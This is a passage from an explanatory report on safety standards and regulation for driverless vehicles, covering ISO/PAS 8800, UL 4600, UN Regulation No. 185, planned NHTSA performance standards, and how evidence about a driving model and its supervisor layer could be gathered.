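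ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both approaches to AI components. It deals with training data, design, testing and monitoring after release, so it covers safety training more fully than the older standards do. Developers have to support their claims about an AI component with evidence, but they can choose between better training and safeguards around the component.

UL 4600 calls for a safety case for the complete vehicle. It lists topics the case should cover but does not prescribe a design or a minimum road-test score. If a company's case relies on a supervisor, the company has to support that part too, including any claim that the supervisor fails independently of the driving model. A company with no supervisor would have to show that its driving model is safe enough alone.

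NVIDIA's Halos programme includes a laboratory that inspects partners' products against standards, including the three from ISO. A successful inspection is evidence that a product meets the standards, but it does not measure how many crashes each layer prevents.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, identifies it as UN Regulation No. 185. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. They must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026).

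According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring vehicles in use than on tests with a fixed pass mark. A parallel set of rules, the UN Global Technical Regulation, combines simulation with tests on tracks and real roads. It defines an automated driving system as all the hardware and software that together perform the driving task. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, adds that the rules set a safety objective without prescribing how engineers should reach it.

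Under that definition, the driving model and its supervisor count as one system, so a manufacturer can rely on either layer as long as the whole system meets the objective. The draft guidance covers normal driving, critical situations and system failures, so a manufacturer without a separate supervisor would still have to show what its car does when something goes wrong.

Monitoring deployed vehicles could eventually provide some of the missing evidence about the two layers. Manufacturers have to report certain events after release. If these included every path a supervisor rejected, regulators could track how interventions change after each round of safety training. Reports of collisions and rule violations alone would show only the failures that got past both layers.

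### US performance standards in preparation

The US has no national performance standard for driverless systems yet. NHTSA plans one that would define the driving skills a system needs and test them with objective, practicable and repeatable methods. The standard was still at the earliest stage in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, with a first request for public comment planned for October 2026. NHTSA is also updating its safety guidance for developers.

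Tests of driving skills would apply to the complete car, so a car could pass a test with a stopped school bus either because its model had learned to wait or because a supervisor held it back. Testing the complete car is reasonable for deciding whether it may use the road. But if the tests are repeatable, there is a risk that a company will train its model on the test scenes and write supervisor rules to match them.

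The US transport secretary called for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing, along with standards written for driverless vehicles, in a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Safety management systems and data-sharing would not in themselves require a separate supervisor. Shared data could still help with the comparison if companies had to report mileage, software versions and interventions together.

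The Streetsblog article argues that the tests should also cover what a car does when ordinary rules stop applying, for example when a police officer overrides a traffic light. It proposes strictly limiting what remote assistants may authorize and recording what they do. The school bus incident in Austin is a good argument for this, because a test of the car alone would have ended with a correct stop, before the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.
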